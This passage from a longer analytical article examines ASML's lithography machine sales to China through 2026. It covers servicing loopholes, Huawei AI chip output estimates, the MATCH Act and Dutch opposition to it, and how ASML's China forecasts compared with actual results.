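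The US government's ability to check is also limited. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that witnesses at a November 2025 House hearing described weak enforcement and staff shortages at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

Servicing is a better-documented gap, but it is also a gap in the rules. US companies cannot service tools in China's advanced fabs without a licence. According to ChinaTalk, the Netherlands and Japan allow their companies to do so, even for models they can no longer sell there. The US government had been trying to change this since at least April 2024, when it sent officials to the Netherlands (Fortune, *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024).

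The committee also found that ASML had applied for US licences to send items to the fabs SwaySure and SiEn and to ASML's own repair subsidiaries in China. None of the applications the committee reviewed had been approved at that point. The committee saw them as evidence that ASML was doing its best to maintain equipment for Huawei's chipmakers, but they also show that the company asked for permission where US law required it.

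Experts disagree about how much a servicing ban would achieve. Some told ChinaTalk's analyst that the machines would stop working within a year. The analyst was more doubtful, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the fabs directly, and Chinese suppliers could replace some parts, including the lasers that provide a DUV machine's light. But the analyst considered lithography the hardest equipment for China to replace, and thought losing ASML's machines might halt China's advanced chipmaking for some years.

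### Chinese AI chips and the machines bought in the surge

Estimates of China's AI chip output differ widely and mostly concern Huawei's Ascend processors. The committee cites a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 in 2025. It also cites an estimate of 800,000 from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and a Financial Times report that implies output equivalent to 250,000 of the most powerful model, the 910C. US companies were expected to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many of them at least twice as powerful.

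The title of SemiAnalysis's article refers to "Die Banks" and "TSMC Continued Production". TSMC is Taiwan's largest contract chipmaker, so part of the 800,000 probably used processors from Taiwan and did not depend on DUV machines in China.

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that production of the 910C would be about 300,000 chips in 2026 if China remained short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Trade figures for 2026 are more recent but provide little information about AI chips. According to data in Zhang's article, China's exports of integrated circuits rose 103.9% by value in the first eight months of 2026, but the average price rose 95.8%, so the number of chips exported grew by only about 4%.

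No published records connect a machine bought in 2023 or 2024 with a particular batch of AI chips. SMIC was already making 7 nm processors for Huawei's 2023 phone, so China did not need the machines it bought in 2024 to make chips at that level, though they could have helped it produce more.

A rough calculation suggests that AI chips alone would need few immersion machines. Suppose that each wafer yields 20 working chips and needs 40 immersion exposures, and that a machine exposes 150 wafers an hour. Making 200,000 chips would then take 10,000 wafers and 400,000 exposures, or less than four months of one machine's time. These are round assumptions, and phone processors use the same production lines. But even if the requirement were ten times higher, three or four machines could meet it, and China bought almost 150 in 2023 and 2024.

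The number of immersion machines is therefore unlikely to limit China's AI chip output. Low yields and the shortage of memory are more plausible limits. This weakens the claim that the surge drove AI chip production, but it also means a fab would need to divert only a handful of machines to make a difference. Stopping new sales would have little effect on China's existing capacity to make AI chips, whereas a servicing ban might affect it sooner.

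### The MATCH Act

The committee made nine recommendations, most of which would widen the rules. It wants country-wide controls on the 1980i and other older immersion machines, and on all equipment that can process 300 mm wafers, with licences normally refused. It also wants allies to stop all equipment sales to restricted entities and to limit servicing. If the allies refuse, it wants Washington to use the foreign direct product rule, under which the US claims control over foreign goods made with American technology. Its other proposals include controls on components for Chinese toolmakers, a ban on using Chinese tools in fabs that use US or allied ones, more money and staff for export control agencies, and rewards for whistleblowers.

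Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, raised ASML's sales again in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 20 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026), he wrote that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn, and urged the administration to curb such sales. ASML was already selling DUV machines there, so he presumably meant a particular model or batch.

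Two days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The bill would write existing US equipment controls into law, so that no president could relax them alone. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match the US restrictions on sales and servicing. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their companies' equipment.

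The bill would end ASML's exports of all immersion DUV machines to China, according to van Gerven's *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (2026). Accounts of the servicing ban differ. ChinaTalk says it covers advanced fabs and the facilities of SMIC, CXMT and the memory chipmaker YMTC. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes a general bar on selling or servicing chip machines in China, with up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The sponsors eased the servicing limits on 16 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, so ChinaTalk's narrower description is probably closer to the current bill.

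ChinaTalk's analyst concluded that the bill would make a real difference to China's use of banned foreign tools but would not stop its chipmaking. The analyst argued that people who consider the largest possible US lead in chips and AI vital to national security should support the bill, but that for others its limited effect might not justify the strain on alliances.

The Dutch government has lobbied against the bill since at least June, when Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, met members of Congress and the US commerce secretary in Washington. In November he told the Dutch parliament that the bill went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all, as Quell reported. The government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders, which the foreign ministry called "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to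 curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

The Dutch parliament then wrote to US lawmakers itself, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and announced his own appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

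Dassen had this bill in mind when he warned in October about speeding up Chinese competitors. He hoped American politicians would see after the November midterm elections that it was a bad idea, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026). The bill had not become law by early December, but a crucial vote in Congress was approaching, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026).

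## What decline did ASML forecast, and what happened?

China's later purchases help show how much of the surge was early buying. ASML repeatedly forecast a decline, but its system sales to China rose in 2024 and fell only about 9% in 2025. They dropped sharply in the first half of 2026, then doubled in the third quarter.

| Date | ASML's forecast | What it measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | China's 2023 volume of DUV machines unlikely to recur in 2024 | Number of machines | Lithography systems sold to China rose from 198 to 247 |
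| January 2024 | Export restrictions would cost 10–15% of China sales | Effect of the rules, not the net change in sales | China system sales rose about 40% |
| October 2024 | China around 20% in 2025 | Share of total net sales | 29.1% |
| During 2025 | China a bit over 25% in 2025 | Share of total net sales | 29.1% |
| October 2025 | Significant fall in China sales in 2026 | Total net sales in euros | Down 5–7% if the 20% forecast below is right |
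| July and October 2026 | China around 20% in 2026 | Share of total net sales | Year unfinished; 19%, 14% and 23% of system sales in the first three quarters |

### The forecasts for 2024

In October 2023, Peter Wennink gave two reasons for his doubts, according to Insider Monkey's transcript. ASML had been supplying China from a backlog of prepaid orders, and the new US rule would stop it from shipping immersion machines to "a handful" of Chinese fabs. Roger Dassen added that China might buy fewer immersion machines, especially high-end ones. China did buy fewer high-end machines, but its extra purchases of the 1980i more than made up for the drop.

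ASML also expected its total sales in 2024 to be similar to those of 2023, and they rose by only 3%. Its forecast was therefore close on total sales but wrong about which customers would buy.

In January 2024, ASML estimated that it would lose business worth 10–15% of its China sales to the Dutch and US restrictions, or about €0.6–1.0 billion based on 2023 system sales of €6.4 billion. TechNode reported this as a forecast that total China sales would drop by 10–15%, but the estimate did not account for other Chinese orders, which more than replaced the lost business. If the estimate was right, China's purchases would have risen by about 50% in 2024 without the restrictions, instead of 40%.

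That loss is well below the €1.8 billion that China probably spent on the newer immersion models in 2023. That estimate may be too high because it is based on rough unit numbers. ASML would also have lost less than the full value of the restricted machines, because some customers could buy a 1980i instead.

### October 2024 and the share price

In October 2024 Dassen said he expected China to provide around 20% of ASML's total revenue in 2025, in line with its share of the backlog. ASML expected total net sales of €30–35 billion that year, so China would have provided €6–7 billion. That would have been a fall of 30–40% from ASML's 2024 sales there, which were €10.2 billion including servicing.

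ASML's shares fell about 16% around those results, but China was only part of the bad news. The €30–35 billion forecast was the lower half of ASML's previous range, and the company blamed slow recovery in markets other than AI. ASML (2024) also reported that net bookings from all countries fell to €2.6 billion, from €5.6 billion in the previous quarter. Investors learned all this at about the same time, so the fall in the share price does not show how much they worried about China.

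ASML's total net sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion, close to the middle of its forecast range. China contributed €9.5 billion, about €3 billion more than the guidance implied, so customers elsewhere bought about €3 billion less. As in 2024, Chinese demand made up for weakness in other markets.

### China sales in 2025

Quartr's *ASML (ASML) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) reports that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. ASML's guidance of 20% and later 25% was for China's share of total net sales, so it should be compared with the 2025 figure of 29.1%, not the 33%.

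China bought about €8.1 billion of systems, only 9% less than in 2024. If sales elsewhere had stayed at their 2024 level, China's share of system sales would have fallen only to 39%. The rest of the fall, to 33%, came from growth elsewhere, mostly in sales of EUV machines, which rose 39% to €11.6 billion.

The quarterly amounts below are calculated in the same way as those for 2023 and 2024, and could be off by about €40 million.

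| Quarter | Net system sales (€bn) | China's share | China (€bn) | All other regions (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 5.74 | 27% | 1.55 | 4.19 |
| Q2 2025 | 5.60 | 27% | 1.51 | 4.09 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.55 | 42% | 2.33 | 3.22 |
| Q4 2025 | 7.58 | 36% | 2.73 | 4.85 |
| Q1 2026 | 6.28 | 19% | 1.19 | 5.09 |
| Q2 2026 | 6.56 | 14% | 0.92 | 5.65 |
| Q3 2026 | 8.37 | 23% | 1.93 | 6.45 |

The shares for the second and third quarters of 2025 come from *ASML Q3 2025 slides* (2025), an article about the company's presentation. Value The Markets' *ASML (NASDAQ: ASML) Boosts 2026 Outlook with €8.8B Q1 Results* (2026) gives the shares for the next two quarters.

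China's purchases in the last quarter of 2025 nearly matched the record €2.8 billion of the third quarter of 2024. ASML had already forecast a decline.

### Is the 2026 fall in euros or only in share?

In October 2025 Christophe Fouquet, Wennink's successor as chief executive, said that China sales in 2026 would "decline significantly compared to our very strong business there" in 2024 and 2025 (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026*, 2025). ASML expected DUV sales to fall and EUV sales to rise (ASML interview transcript, 2025). Van Gerven wrote in *ASML remains cautious about 2026* (2025) that China's "buying spree is fading", and heise online ran a headline predicting that ASML's China revenue would "collapse".

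ASML's system sales to China fell in absolute terms at the start of 2026, from €2.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to €1.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and then to €0.9 billion, the lowest since early 2023. Memory chipmakers were buying heavily at the same time, and South Korea took 45% of system sales in the first quarter, which pushed China's share down further.

Chinese purchases then recovered. 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives China's share in the third quarter as 23%, or about €2.7 billion. The share is plausible, but the amount should be €1.9 billion, because the article applies a share of system sales to total net sales. 中财网's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that China revenue rose 109.5% from the second quarter, which almost exactly matches a rise from 14% to 23% of system sales.

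In the first nine months of 2026, ASML sold about €4.0 billion of systems to China, a quarter less than the €5.4 billion it sold there in the same period of 2025. So far, both the value of these sales and China's share of ASML's system sales have fallen.

For the full year, the decline may be mostly in China's share of sales rather than in the amount sold there. In a July 2026 interview transcript, ASML (2026) still put China at about 20% of total net sales. Until that month, ASML had forecast total sales of €36–40 billion, so 20% meant €7.2–8.0 billion, or 16–24% less than in 2025. By October the forecast had risen to €44–45 billion, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). A 20% share of that is €8.8–9.0 billion, only 5–7% less than in 2025. Even if sales to China had stayed at their 2025 level, China's share would have fallen from 29% to 21%, because demand for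 AI chips has raised sales elsewhere.

For China to account for 20% of ASML's sales in 2026, it would have to buy about €2.8 billion of machines in the fourth quarter, matching the 2024 record. A 19% share would require about €2.3 billion. Both figures assume that China again buys about a sixth of ASML's servicing and upgrades, as it did in 2025, which would come to about €2.1 billion for the year. At a 20% share, machine sales to China would total about €6.8 billion in 2026, 16% less than in 2025, and growth in servicing would offset part of the decline.

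### Why the forecasts missed

ASML underestimated new orders from China. In its 2023 forecast, it assumed that deliveries there would fall once it had worked through its backlog, but part of that backlog remained and Chinese customers kept placing new orders. ASML also had capacity for these orders because customers elsewhere were buying fewer machines.

The 2025 guidance repeated the mistake. Dassen had based it partly on China's share of the backlog, which was 20% of just over €36 billion, or about €7.2 billion. ASML delivered €1.9 billion of systems to China in the last quarter of 2024, which left at most €5.3 billion of those orders for 2025, but it delivered €8.1 billion that year. Chinese customers must therefore have placed at least €2.8 billion of new orders and received the machines by the end of 2025, which is about as much as the guidance missed by.

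A backlog predicts sales poorly when customers can order and receive machines within about a year. Such quick delivery is more likely for DUV machines than for EUV machines, which take 12 to 18 months from order to delivery, according to 虎嗅网.

New buyers may have made ASML's Chinese sales harder to forecast. The House committee found that newer companies such as SwaySure were among the toolmakers' largest Chinese customers in 2024. But ASML does not publish its Chinese sales by customer, so the effect of these buyers on the 2025 figures is unknown. ASML also stopped publishing quarterly bookings in 2026, which makes its China forecasts harder to check.

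ASML correctly forecast that China would buy less in 2026, at least through the first nine months, but it greatly underestimated total demand for its machines. In October 2025 it said only that total sales in 2026 would not fall below the 2025 level. By October 2026 it expected them to grow by about 36%. It had also forecast a decline in DUV sales, but now expects combined sales of DUV machines and measuring and inspection tools to grow by about 25%. Some of the extra demand is Chinese. Dassen said in July that this Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for the domestic market, according to 钛媒体's *阿斯麦CFO：2026年中国大陆市场销售额占比预计维持在20%左右，相比此前预期没有变化* (2026).

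### Did early buying cause a slump?

Single quarters give a misleading picture, because a few deliveries can move a lot of revenue from one to the next. The strong end of 2025 and the weak start of 2026 may partly reflect such timing. Twelve-month totals are steadier:

| Twelve months to | China system purchases (€bn) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 9.3 | |
| September 2025 | 7.3 | −21% |
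| September 2026 | 6.8 | −7% |

China's purchases fell by a fifth after the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the 1980i, and then fell by much less. They were still about three times the 2022 total of €2.3 billion. Demand grew by less than this, because ASML was filling less than half of Chinese orders in 2022. If it had filled them all, China's purchases that year would have been more than €4.6 billion.

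These totals allow a rough estimate of early buying. If underlying demand was the same in all three years, and customers moved some purchases into the first year from the other two, demand would average €7.8 billion a year. The first year's excess would be €1.5 billion, about a sixth of China's purchases that year. If customers moved purchases only from the second year, the excess would be about €1.0 billion.

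The true amount could be lower, because old backlog also raised deliveries in the first year. It could be higher if underlying demand was growing, or if buyers were still ordering ahead of need in 2025 and 2026. The second possibility is serious because the MATCH Act gave buyers a new reason to hurry in 2026. Continued buying is therefore weaker evidence against stockpiling than it would be if the threat of new restrictions had passed.

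Still, if chipmakers had hoarded heavily, sales should have fallen further and for longer by now. Two years after the peak, a chipmaker with many unused machines would have little reason to buy more of the same kind. The gradual decline fits continued fab construction, with some purchases made early, better than it fits a large stockpile.

### Demand in 2027

ASML no longer describes China as a market returning to normal after an unusual boom. In October 2026 Fouquet said that demand there remained strong and that fab construction would support it in 2027 and beyond, Zhang reported. ASML has an interest in reassuring investors, but when its recent forecasts for China were wrong, they were mostly too pessimistic.

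Supply may limit sales more than demand does. ASML (2026) announced in July that it planned to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30%, from about 130 in 2026 to roughly 170 in 2027. By October its managers said that supply would still fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Chinese customers got machines in 2023 and 2024 that customers elsewhere had postponed, but in 2027 they will have to compete for supply, so their orders could again go partly unfilled.

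Investors also worry about Chinese competition. In late July 2026, a rumour of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV machines sent shares in ASML and other equipment makers down about 7% during the day, according to 虎嗅网. The more immediate risk is the MATCH Act, which would end ASML's immersion sales to China regardless of demand.
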